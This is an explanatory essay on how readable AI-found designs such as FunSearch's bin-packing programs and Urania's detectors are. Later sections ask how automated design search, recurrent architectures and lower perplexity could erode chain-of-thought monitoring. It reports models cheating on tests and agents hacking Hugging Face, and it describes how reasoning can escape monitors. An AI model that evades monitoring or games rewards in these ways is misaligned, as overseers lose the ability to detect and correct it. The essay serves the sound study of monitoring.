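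### Do better designs get more complicated?

Wen and colleagues found that the complexity of their agents' methods rose early in the search along with the performance gap recovered, but later stayed nearly flat while performance kept improving. They had worried that the agents would stack up twenty tricks, which would make a method hard to read and reproduce and suggest that it fitted only one dataset. They measured complexity using a score from Claude, the number of lines of code, and the number of lines in a summary of the method in pseudocode (a mixture of code and plain English).

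The agents probably kept their methods short by pruning them as they went. Wen and colleagues say the agents usually ran extensive ablations, which removed most of the parts that did nothing. A search that only mutates and selects doesn't include this pruning, as Lion's raw program illustrates. The measurements come from one research problem. A high mark from Claude for simplicity also doesn't guarantee that people will find the code simple, especially since the agents were copies of Claude too. The two line counts don't depend on Claude's judgment.

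The researchers describe most of the ideas as "very intuitive and simple". In one, the strong model trains first on the half of the examples its weak teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate, so that it learns from the reliable labels before the doubtful ones. They call a few other ideas alien. A person can follow each step of one of these, though few people would have thought of the combination. It scores every training example on whether the strong model's internal representation predicts the teacher's label, whether similar examples have the same label, how many similar examples there are, and whether the teacher was moderately unsure, then keeps the higher-scoring half.

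Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking these methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. Nobody timed either activity, but their impression supports the reply more directly than any count of lines does. They think searches that reward only the outcome will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, so they suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

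### From single settings to learned optimizers

How well the reply holds depends on what the search returns. The table ranks six kinds of AI-found design from easiest to hardest to read. The order is rough. For example, a long list of interacting settings may well be harder to follow than Lion.

| Kind of design | Example | What a reader has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | A learning rate that goes from 0.004 to 0.008 | One number in a program that people already know |
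| Edits to a training recipe | Replacing Adam with AdamW | A few changed lines and the code around them |
| Symbolic rules | Lion; the scheduling formula | A complete formula with familiar terms |
| Architecture graphs | BlockQNN's networks of repeated blocks | Familiar layers, and the effect of an unfamiliar way of connecting them |
| Agent programs | The scaffolds that searches built for mathematics problems | Up to hundreds of lines, and a language model that the program calls |
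| Learned optimizers | An update rule that is itself a neural network | Weights |

Programs vary widely within this ranking, depending on how much of the code is new. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025) distinguishes searches that evolve one component inside a fixed algorithm from searches, like its own, that evolve complete programs. When only one component evolves, the reader has one new function to learn and can rely on the surrounding algorithm, which people wrote. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds. Agent programs are harder still to understand, because what they do also depends on the weights of the language model they call.

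The reply fails for learned optimizers. To make one, researchers train a neural network to output the next update or the next set of values to try. The design then consists largely of weights, so it loses its size advantage, and there is no line of code for a programmer to delete. When such an optimizer trains another network, both that network's weights and the rule that set them are unreadable.

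In *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, Debnath (2026) built a network that searches for good settings of a robot's controller, given only the settings tried so far and their scores. Most research on learned optimizers tests whether they beat the alternatives, and Debnath compares this one with 12 others on 15 control tasks. He also investigates whether a learned optimizer relies on how well each attempt scored or mainly on the pattern of what it had already tried. He trained the network to keep these two kinds of information separate so that he could measure how much it depends on each. No such experiment is necessary for Lion, because its formula shows that the update depends on the gradient, the momentum and the weight.

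Some designs mix a readable algorithm with learned parts. In *deep unfolding*, engineers turn the steps of a known algorithm into the layers of a network and use training to set some of the numbers. The review *Deep Unfolding* (2025) describes ordinary end-to-end networks as black boxes and unfolded networks as keeping enough of the algorithm's structure for engineers to retrain or adjust one part at a time.

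*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a work on coding agents that do research, studies a learned optimizer of this mixed kind. The optimizer starts as an exact copy of a standard algorithm, and small networks then learn to multiply some of the algorithm's quantities by factors within fixed limits. The study examines how much of the optimizer's advantage comes from the standard algorithm and how much from the networks. A reader can't say why a network produced a particular factor but can see the factor's limits in the formula.

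## Readable designs that remain hard to understand

Reading every line of an AI-found program is easier than predicting what it will do with a new input, explaining why it beats the alternatives, or using its idea elsewhere. People tend to say they understand a program after doing any one of these. The case for readable code assumes that reading leads to the other three. It largely did with Lion, where a careful reader can work out from the three lines of code how to set the learning rate.

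FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, produced a group of short programs for packing items into bins. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described FunSearch's programs as interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez, two computer scientists at French research institutes, later tried to interpret the packing programs. They made sense of one fairly easily, but of another only after several rounds of experiments (*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, 2025, revised June 2026).

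### Packing items as they arrive

In *online bin packing*, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows what comes next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible, all of the same capacity. The same problem comes up when a factory cuts lengths of material or a computer cluster schedules jobs. A packing program scores every bin and puts the item into the one with the highest score.

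The best-known rule, *BestFit*, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it, which leaves the smallest possible gap. *FirstFit* uses the earliest bin with room, and *WorstFit* uses the emptiest bin already in use.

People can do all four things with BestFit. They can read it in one sentence, predict its next move, and see the reason behind it, which is that small gaps waste little space. It also works on a wide range of problems. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran ten packing rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets, and BestFit came first overall.

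FunSearch started from BestFit and went through on the order of a million new scoring functions. Two of the results matter here:

- *c12* is for items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and bins that hold 150.
- *c14* is for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which here is a hump with an average of about 40, and bins that hold 100.

Both did well on new items of the same kind. On the largest problems of the first kind, c12 used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while BestFit used 4.94% more. For 100,000 Weibull items, FunSearch used 0.03% more bins than the minimum and BestFit used 3.79% more.

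Romera-Paredes and colleagues used "interpretable" to mean that the programs are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". They also described a strategy shared by several of the packing programs, which use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise usually choose a bin with more room. This avoids leaving small gaps that will probably never be filled.

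### The gap that c12 avoids

Let *r* be the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in. The program c12 is a list of 11 cases that turn *r* into a score. A bin scores between 1 and 4 if *r* is at most 7, with tighter fits scoring higher. It scores between 0.9 and 0.98 if *r* is from 8 to 21, and 0.99 if *r* is larger. If bins tie for the highest score, the item goes into the earliest of them.

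Suppose an item of size 60 arrives, and the bins have 75, 90 and 150 units free.

| Free space | Space left after the item (*r*) | c12's score | Who chooses this bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 0.97 | BestFit |
| 90 | 30 | 0.99 | c12 |
| 150 (an empty bin) | 90 | 0.99 | Neither |

BestFit leaves 15 units free and c12 leaves 30. No item is smaller than 20 units, so BestFit's 15 would never be filled. The 30 units that c12 leaves can still hold a later item, and the bin with 75 units free remains available for an item of about 70.

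Predicting c12's behavior takes more care than reading it. Six of its 11 cases cover the values of *r* from 8 to 21, with scores that rise from 0.9 through 0.95 and 0.97 to 0.98. The differences between these scores look carefully tuned but have no effect, because an empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the program never chooses a bin from any of the six cases. To notice this, a reader has to think about which other bins will be in the comparison, and that information isn't in the list of cases.

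Herrmann and Pallez therefore replaced c12 with a simpler rule. It puts each item in the fullest bin that would have less than 7 units left afterward. If there is no such bin, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 left. On 1,000 test problems with 500 items each, this rule used as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and never differed by more than one bin.

They also proposed two reasons for c12's average gain of 2.0% over BestFit: the minimum item size, which makes any gap under 20 units useless, and the large number of items. After the choice in the table, c12 will fill the 30-unit gap only with an item of size 23 to 30, since anything smaller would leave more than 7 units. About one item in ten is in that range, so the gap may stay open for a while. If the items run out first, the space is wasted. BestFit does better on average with fewer than about 90 items, a threshold that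 isn't in the code either.

### A line that subtracts a neighbor's score

The other program, c14, is only a few lines long. Let *s* be the item's size, *b* a bin's free space and *c* the free space of the emptiest bin, which is 100 as long as there is an empty one. The program makes three calculations:

1. For each bin, *f* = (*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³.
2. If the item would not fill the bin exactly, change the sign of *f*.
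3. From each bin's score, subtract the score of the bin before it in the list.

The first two steps are fairly easy to follow. Only a bin that the item would fill exactly keeps a positive score, so the program chooses such a bin if there is one. Otherwise it chooses the bin with the smallest *f*, which for most items is an empty bin. If the program stopped here, it would pack badly, because it would usually open a new bin when an item didn't exactly fill an old one.

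The third step prevents this, but it makes each bin's score depend on the bin before it. For example, an item of size 40 might arrive when two bins have 50 and 70 units free and the next bin is empty.

| Free space, in list order | Scores after step 2 | Scores after step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 100 | −64.1, −25.6, −6.4 | −64.1, 38.5, 19.2 | The item goes into the bin with 70 free |
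| 70, 50, 100 | −25.6, −64.1, −6.4 | −25.6, −38.5, 57.7 | The program opens a new bin |

Both rows contain the same bins in a different order. No sensible packing strategy would depend on this order. A programmer can follow each subtraction without knowing what the program will tend to do over thousands of items.

Herrmann and Pallez write that they could get no further by reading and had to turn to experiments. The third step gives a bin a high score if it is fairly empty or if the bin before it is fairly full, which suggested a comparison with WorstFit. They ran c14 and WorstFit on 50,000 items and compared their choices one by one. When both put an item in a bin already in use, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit still had room in an existing one.

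They then plotted how much space WorstFit would have left in just those cases of disagreement. Most of the gaps were smaller than about 20 units. So, roughly, c14 takes a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest existing bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and opens a new bin if not. The threshold, which they put at 21 elsewhere in the study, does not appear in the code. It comes from how the formula, the subtraction and the typical item sizes interact. Even so, c14 departs from this description noticeably often.

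Once the threshold is known, c14's success can be explained in much the same way as c12's. Only about 8% of the Weibull items are smaller than 20, so a gap of that size is hard to fill.

A later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), produced another program for the Weibull items. This program's scores don't depend on neighboring bins, but Herrmann and Pallez still found it largely unexplainable. One term adds an extra 0.5 to the score of any bin whose free space is more than four times the item's size. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, so the term favors these bins, even though a comment in the code describes it as a way "to penalize large bins".

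### A rule with two numbers

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote down the idea that they believed the programs had in common, with two adjustable numbers *a* and *b* (this *b* is a threshold, no longer a bin's free space):

1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin in which at least *b* units would remain, chosen by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
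3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

They tried many pairs of values for each kind of item and kept the best.

| Items | Best version of the rule | Average gain over BestFit | Average gain over AI-found programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20 to 100, equally likely | FirstFit, *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% over c12 |
| Weibull | WorstFit, *a* = 1, *b* = 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH |

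FunSearch had already found most of these gains. Of the 2.71% gain in the first row, 2.0 points came from c12, and c14 accounted for nearly all of the 3.39% gain. Choosing the best of many pairs may also have slightly inflated the smallest margins. People mainly added a rule that others can explain and adapt.

Simple arithmetic suggests why *b* should be somewhat above 20 in the first row. With *a* = 5, a later item closes a gap if it is at most 5 units smaller than the gap. Since the smallest item is 20, only an item of exactly 20 can close a gap of 20, but six different sizes can close a gap of 25. So the best *b* should be roughly the smallest item size plus *a*. Several other pairs do almost as well as 5 and 24, so the exact values are weak evidence. But if the argument is right, raising the smallest item size to 30 should raise the best *b* to about 35, which anyone could test on a laptop.

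Herrmann and Pallez also tried the two-number rule on several other uniform and Weibull distributions, choosing new values of *a* and *b* for each. The best version beat BestFit and all the AI-found programs in the comparison on every distribution. Choosing the values took minutes on a laptop. The rule still needs many items and few small ones. In the worst case it can use *c*/(*c* − *b*) times the ideal number of bins, where *c* is the capacity. For a capacity of 150 and *b* = 24, this is 19% more than the ideal number.

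Sim and colleagues had earlier tried to improve c12 without such an account of how it works. They gave its ten thresholds to a standard tuning program, which tested 5,000 settings on only five problems. On the largest test problems, the tuned c12 used 5.16% more bins than the minimum, compared with 2.47% for the original. The small tuning set probably explains much of the failure, but the program also had to adjust ten thresholds, and Herrmann and Pallez found that only two really matter.

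Sim and colleagues also tested the programs unchanged on the 12 datasets. c14 came last, using on average 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.85% for BestFit. The other program, c12, came second, probably because it acts almost exactly like FirstFit on many of these datasets. Their bins hold between 1,000 and 1.5 million units, so a gap of 21 is tiny and c12's special cases rarely apply. Its high rank may therefore not mean that the new part of the program is a good general rule.

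### How much the code helped

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that c14 is not interpretable. They borrow a definition from earlier work, under which a method is interpretable if users can "correctly and efficiently predict" what it will do. In their view, someone who looked at the code of c14 or EoH could not have predicted that it would beat BestFit. They say that a complete black box would have required the same experiments.

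That last claim seems too strong. They learned from the code that c14 always takes a perfect fit, and the third step gave them the idea of comparing it with WorstFit. They would have found neither hint in a neural network trained to pack bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had said only that programs are easier to understand than lists of numbers, and nothing about c14 contradicts this. But that comparison doesn't imply that anyone had understood c14.

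The result also supports optimism about AI-found designs, because Herrmann and Pallez recovered the principle behind a very odd program and improved on it. They did have help, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described half of the strategy in 2023. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped. A researcher who doesn't know this may give up after a week, so a program that nobody understands can still be useful as proof that a better strategy exists.

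It's hard to say how much effort the explanation took. Herrmann and Pallez report only the experiments that worked, but they mention multiple attempts and the need for expertise in scheduling. Their study came almost two years after FunSearch was published. Of the 744 papers that had cited FunSearch by October 2025, 91 mentioned bin packing, and Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the packing programs themselves. The programs may have been too obscure to build on. But Herrmann and Pallez also suspect that nobody had studied these particular items before because nobody thought them important, in which case few people had a reason to try.

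On another problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues did get a new idea from reading code that FunSearch wrote. They wanted large sets of points in which no three lie on a line, and FunSearch wrote a program that builds such sets from a smaller pattern with 12 coordinates. This raised a lower bound that mathematicians care about from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the code treated the coordinates in four groups of three, and they confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the pattern unchanged. They then had FunSearch search only for patterns with this kind of symmetry, which greatly narrowed the search, and the bound rose to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. They could reuse the idea without explaining why symmetric patterns do well, so the four achievements don't have to come in a fixed order.

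### Why short rules can be hard to explain

A short program is quick to read, but its behavior can still be complicated because each step changes the situation that the next step faces. When c12 puts an item of size 60 into one bin, it changes the choices for every later item. Whether the placement was good depends on hundreds of items that haven't arrived yet.

Training rules are an extreme case, since they do nothing useful in a single step. The simplest example is a network with one weight *w*, whose loss is ½*hw*². The number *h* says how sharply the loss curves, and it depends on the data. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts the learning rate *η* times the gradient *hw*, so each step multiplies the weight by a fixed factor:

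new *w* = (1 − *ηh*) *w*.

When *η* = 0.1 and *h* = 19, the factor is −0.9, and after 100 steps the weight has shrunk to less than a thirty-thousandth of its starting value, as it should in training. If *h* is 21 instead, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps the weight is almost 14,000 times its starting value. The rule is the same in both cases, so someone who reads it without knowing *h* can't tell whether the weight will shrink or grow.

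In this example, a student can compute *h* and settle the question. A real network has a different curvature in each of billions of directions, and all of them change as the weights change, over as many as millions of steps. So engineers usually have to train something with a new optimizer to find out whether it helps. The learning algorithms evolved by AutoML-Zero were readable in this same limited sense. One of them set its learning rate from the average of its weights, for no known reason.

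Bin packing is very different from neural network design, and much easier to study. Herrmann and Pallez could log every choice that c14 made and repeat a test 1,000 times in minutes. A thousand runs of the nanochat model, at 1.8 hours each, would occupy its eight-chip machine for 75 days. But most edits to a training recipe are less peculiar than c14. Doubling a layer's learning rate, for example, is a familiar change, and engineers have some idea of its usual effects. The packing study shows that a simple principle can be hard to see in readable code, but not how often this happens in machine learning.

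### Detector designs that took months to explain

Physicists have had a similar experience with plans for a machine. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along two 4 km arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters the light that comes out. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used an optimization program named Urania to look for better layouts.

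Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters (partly transparent mirrors that divide a beam) and adjusts hundreds of numbers, such as the distances between parts and the share of light that each mirror lets through. A mirror that lets nearly all light through has almost no effect, so Urania can in effect add or remove parts by adjusting these numbers gradually. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that did better in simulation than Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. The researchers had first tuned Voyager's settings for the same signals, so the comparison was fair.

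Every such design is a diagram of standard parts, with a length or a percentage beside each. A specialist can read it, and a simulator can predict its sensitivity at any frequency, but the physicists still didn't know why the designs worked. Adhikari, who led the team that optimized LIGO in the mid-2000s, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". He says he would have called even the cleaned-up version ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

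The clean-up was a form of ablation. The researchers set each mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible and kept the new setting if the sensitivity hardly changed. This usually removed most of the lasers. They manually replaced some groups of parts with a single mirror that had the same effect, then optimized what was left. They needed months more to understand the result.

Krenn and colleagues have published explanations of three designs, each for a different kind of signal:

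- The general-purpose design sends the outgoing light through an extra cavity 3 km long. This cancels much of the noise that arises when the light itself pushes on the mirrors. According to Quanta Magazine, Russian physicists had worked out the likely principle decades ago, but nobody had tried it in an experiment. The design also leaks a little light back into the detector, which improves its sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.
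- The design for exploding stars includes a cavity with mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, so that light can easily move them. To check that this mattered, the researchers gave every mirror an infinite mass in the simulator. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly.
- The design for the aftermath of neutron star collisions uses a similar light cavity, but one of its lasers enters from an unusual place. Krenn and colleagues call it the most unintuitive of the three. To get a version simple enough to present, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original.

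The researchers could explain these designs because physicists already had a theory of noise in such detectors and had named many of the effects that Urania combined. Most of the designs they examined also shared an L-shaped arrangement with a laser feeding each arm from the side, so one explanation of that part covers many designs. People who study training recipes have fewer established mechanisms to recognize.

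The German magazine Spektrum's claim that nobody understands why the AI's solution works is wrong about the three designs above but closer to the truth about the rest of the collection. When the study appeared in a journal in 2025, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* reported that Urania had rediscovered many known techniques, but that many of its tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers. The researchers have published all 50 designs so that others can work on them. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argue that physicists will need new tools to interpret designs like these.

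Nobody has built any of the detectors, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, so the sensitivities and the explanations rest on simulation. However, an earlier design from Krenn's group has been tested experimentally. The layout, for entangling photons that had never interacted, looked so unfamiliar that Krenn was sure it must be wrong. His team confirmed it with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a group led from Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

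Knowing how the detectors work has already helped fix one flaw. Urania's score did not include noise from heat in the mirrors' coatings. Krenn and colleagues calculated that this noise was unacceptably high in the simplified designs with short cavities. A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which reduces the noise, so they raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and ran the optimization again.

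## What an unexplained design does to the study of its weights

Once a physicist has explained one of Urania's detectors, the work is finished, because its diagram describes the whole machine. With a neural network, people also have to study the weights trained under the design. The nanochat model with the agent's 20 changes presents both problems, and they can make each other worse. A new design can break the usual tools for studying weights, hide clues about what the network learned, or make results from earlier networks irrelevant. If it does none of these, two teams could split the work, with one running ablations on the changes and the other studying the weights.

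### Tools that assume a structure

Researchers developed most of their tools for reading language models on the *transformer*, the architecture behind nearly all of today's leading models. Each layer of a transformer reads a shared running total, the *residual stream*, and adds something to it. If the total starts at *x*₀ and layer *l* adds *f*ₗ, then after *L* layers it is

*x* = *x*₀ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*_L.

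The network multiplies this total by a matrix *U* to get a score for each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each score is a sum with one term per layer, so an analyst can find which layer raised the score of the word "Paris" the most. The *logit lens*, a popular tool, applies *U* to the total partway through the network to show which word scores highest at that point.

Suppose a search adds a line that subtracts a share *λ* of the halfway total from the final total, as one of nanochat's components does in a similar way. Layers in the first half now contribute (1 − *λ*)*f*ₗ, while later layers still contribute *f*ₗ. If *λ* is 0.5, an analyst who uses the old formula will credit the early layers with twice their actual contribution. An analyst who has read the new line can easily correct the formula. If the line had instead multiplied the two totals entry by entry, the score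 would no longer split into one term per layer, and the analyst would need another method. A search that selects on performance alone does not favor the line that is easier to analyze.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) consider a more extreme case, *open-ended search*, which has no single target and keeps producing new things, as biological evolution does. They expect such searches to invent whole architectures and learning algorithms. The interpretability methods they list, such as finding the inputs that make a particular neuron respond, often need manual analysis and fit particular kinds of network. Evolution produced the brain, which neuroscientists still have not reverse-engineered. Ecoffet and colleagues think that even a moderately complex invented architecture could take "inordinate human effort" to understand. They would like researchers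 to find automatic ways to understand new architectures and, in the meantime, suggest testing existing tools on the products of today's searches.

Comparing a network of unexplained design to a brain probably overstates how hard the network would be to study. Engineers can read the code of even the strangest artificial network, record the activity of every unit, and rerun the network with one unit changed. Neuroscientists can't do the equivalent with a brain. Most edits to a transformer also leave most of its structure unchanged. A design change is more likely to break a tool that depends on one particular feature, and the tool that safety researchers have argued about most in 2026 depends on models writing down their reasoning.

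### Reasoning that people can read

A language model usually solves a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why transformers have to do this. While the network computes one token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. It can return to the lower layers only as text, which the network reads back in. So if each step of a calculation depends on the one before, a network with *L* layers can take roughly *L* steps before it has to write something. A problem that needs *S* such steps needs at least about

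*S* / *L*

written tokens. With 10,000 steps and 100 layers, that is 100 tokens.

This limit doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. In practice, models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their normal senses. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks, people can read some of the reasoning that a model relies on. Models that cheat often write things like "Let's hack". According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running.

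The 2025 paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes this opportunity as fragile. A new architecture could threaten it by passing intermediate results along as lists of numbers, without having to write them down. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called a move to such architectures "probably most worrying". The paper suggests that developers weigh whether to go ahead with such an architecture and, if they release the model, publicly explain their decision.

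The issue became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Information* reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, which means running the same layers more than once for each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this could be "the single worst development" so far for keeping AI safe, if the report was accurate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that it uses recurrence. Both men helped write the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report losses of this kind. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes Pachocki's involvement in that paper.

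By the formula above, doubling the depth only halves the minimum amount of writing, but a network that makes better use of each layer also needs to write less. OpenAI's report on Astra, which Davies and Bearman quote, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a greatly expanded set of tasks that the model can do without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible, and Anthropic has similar concerns about its most powerful models.

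None of this shows that automated search has made models harder to monitor. As far as anyone has reported, people at OpenAI chose Astra's design, probably because recurrence gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A design can make the weights harder to study even if its makers can explain it. In an automated search, this could happen without anyone deciding that it should. An agent could make autoresearch's model recurrent with one extra line of code that puts its layers inside a loop. The loop might not improve the score, because it would use up some of the five minutes. If it did, a reviewer could easily read the line but would have to know about the monitoring problem to object to it.

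### The training recipe as evidence

People who can't read a network's weights can still infer things about them from how the network was trained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats on one test in ten. If nobody has trained it to make its reasoning look good, it mentions the cheating 80% of the time. If training penalized suspicious remarks, it mentions the cheating only 20% of the time. An investigator reads a transcript in which the reasoning looks clean. The chance that the model cheated anyway is

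- 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%, without the penalty
- 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9), or about 8%, with it.

The transcript is the same in both cases, but the risk is almost four times as high with the penalty. An investigator who doesn't know the recipe can't tell which figure applies.

An AI agent searching for a faster training recipe might add a small penalty for long reasoning. Researchers may find the penalty easily, but its effect on the weights is harder to know. Korbak and colleagues mention that such a penalty could lead a model to skip important steps in what it writes. The agent's log would record a speedup, and this side effect would not be apparent from the code. Researchers can draw on experience with many earlier models for familiar parts of a recipe, but they have no such experience with a part that an automated search has just produced.

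They are gaining that experience with some common ingredients. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text that other models wrote can each make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The study also found that lower *perplexity* and some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text and equals 2 raised to the average number of bits per token.

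This last result matters for design search because autoresearch optimizes almost the same quantity. If a token averages four bytes, a score of *b* bits per byte corresponds to a perplexity of 2⁴ᵇ, so the overnight run that lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 would have lowered perplexity from about 15.9 to 14.7. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at reasoning without writing, and calls on all the leading labs to publish the relationship for their own models. The nanochat models are far too weak for this to matter. But if labs carry the best ideas from small searches over to large models, as Karpathy expects, selecting by this score will in effect favor models that need to write less.

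Human researchers who lower perplexity have the same effect, so avoiding it entirely would mean not improving language models. A search produces the effect faster and logs each step as an improvement.

### Results that a new design can overturn

In April 2026, *The Depth Ceiling* reported that language models struggle to work out complex plans without writing, and called this a "crucial safety margin" for monitoring. Astra appeared five months later. It may still fail those planning tests, but the April results don't show whether it does, because they came from models with certain designs. Applying them to a new model requires knowing which features of the old designs they depended on.

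Researchers need time to explain a new design. Two years passed between FunSearch's packing programs and a good explanation of them. If laboratories change their designs every few weeks, interpretability researchers may spend much of their time explaining models that are already obsolete. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them raised a broader worry, that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The sample was not random, and some of the 17 were thinking more of regulation than of science.

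Some methods still work when a model's design changes. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared small models that write out their reasoning with models that keep it in lists of numbers. They put a hint in each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and trained the models to use hints. They then tested whether different monitors could detect when the hint had changed a model's answer.

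The most consistent monitor was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity as it answers, and it worked whether or not the model wrote anything. On mathematics problems, monitors that read the written reasoning could do as well, because when a model had copied the hint, its written steps often didn't lead to its answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their set-up, the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is in words.

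This is encouraging, though the models had only about a billion weights and the probe had to detect only one known behavior. The researchers trained the probe on examples they had labeled by running each question with and without the hint. Nobody has such labels for a kind of misbehavior they haven't thought of, but a person reading a chain of thought may notice something unexpected. Outsiders who can use a model only through its text can't apply a probe.

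### Will the learning algorithm stay human?

All this would matter less if automated searches only adjusted the details of designs that people understand. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this is how they will be used. He rejects the idea that people will create artificial general intelligence as evolution created the brain, by running an outer search that invents a learning algorithm they can't understand. He expects searches to set things like the number of layers and the learning rate, while the main algorithm remains "primarily designed by a human". He gives three main reasons.

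First, automated design suits algorithms that are quick to run and extremely complicated, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run and works by a few simple principles. Second, because each trial is slow, an outer search gets very little information to design with. Third, an algorithm hidden in a network's weights runs inefficiently. For example, a network has to sort a list by multiplying matrices, while a programmer who knew that sorting was needed would use a much faster routine.

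Several commenters disagreed. One asked why Byrnes had ignored AutoML-Zero and a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. He replied that the search in the 2021 study had chosen only a loss function, which he put at no more than 104 bits, to insert into thousands of lines of code written by humans. The researchers could write the function down and explain why it made sense, and they had deliberately built a search space that contained temporal-difference learning.

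Another commenter brought up GPT-3, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Training produced that ability without anyone programming it, so by some definitions people had already built a learning algorithm they didn't understand. Byrnes agreed that this was true in a sense but doubted that it was the right kind of learning for general intelligence. On efficiency, Byrnes had expected a slowdown of several orders of magnitude, while a commenter expected much less than a factor of ten.

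Five years later, the argument about information still looks sound for the score itself. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and kept 20. The record of which ones it kept carries about 130 bits, the same as 16 typed characters. The agent also receives the scores, which add a little more. The total is too little information to design a learning algorithm from scratch.

But the agent starts with what a language model has learned from an enormous amount of code and research. It can write a hundred-line component in one attempt, which the search then accepts in a single decision. The slow outer loop limits how much the agent can learn from the score, but not how complicated its proposals can be. The efficiency argument has weakened too. Byrnes said in the comments that an automated search over low-level machine code would solve the problem, but he didn't think it was feasible. Agents now search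 over ordinary program code, which compilers turn into efficient machine instructions.

His conclusion has held up better than these two arguments. Most of the AI-found designs that people have examined build on human ones, perhaps because the agents learned to program from human examples.

### Making readability part of the score

A search drops readable structure because nothing in its score rewards keeping it, which suggests an obvious remedy. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, tried it on networks that classify images. Each candidate design consisted of a small block with six connections, and each connection could be one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible blocks. An evolutionary search trained the candidates and scored them on accuracy and on what the researchers called *introspectability*. To compute this,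 they averaged the network's internal activity over all the images of each class. If *D* is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated, then

introspectability = the average of *D*(activity for class *c*, activity for class *k*) over all pairs of classes.

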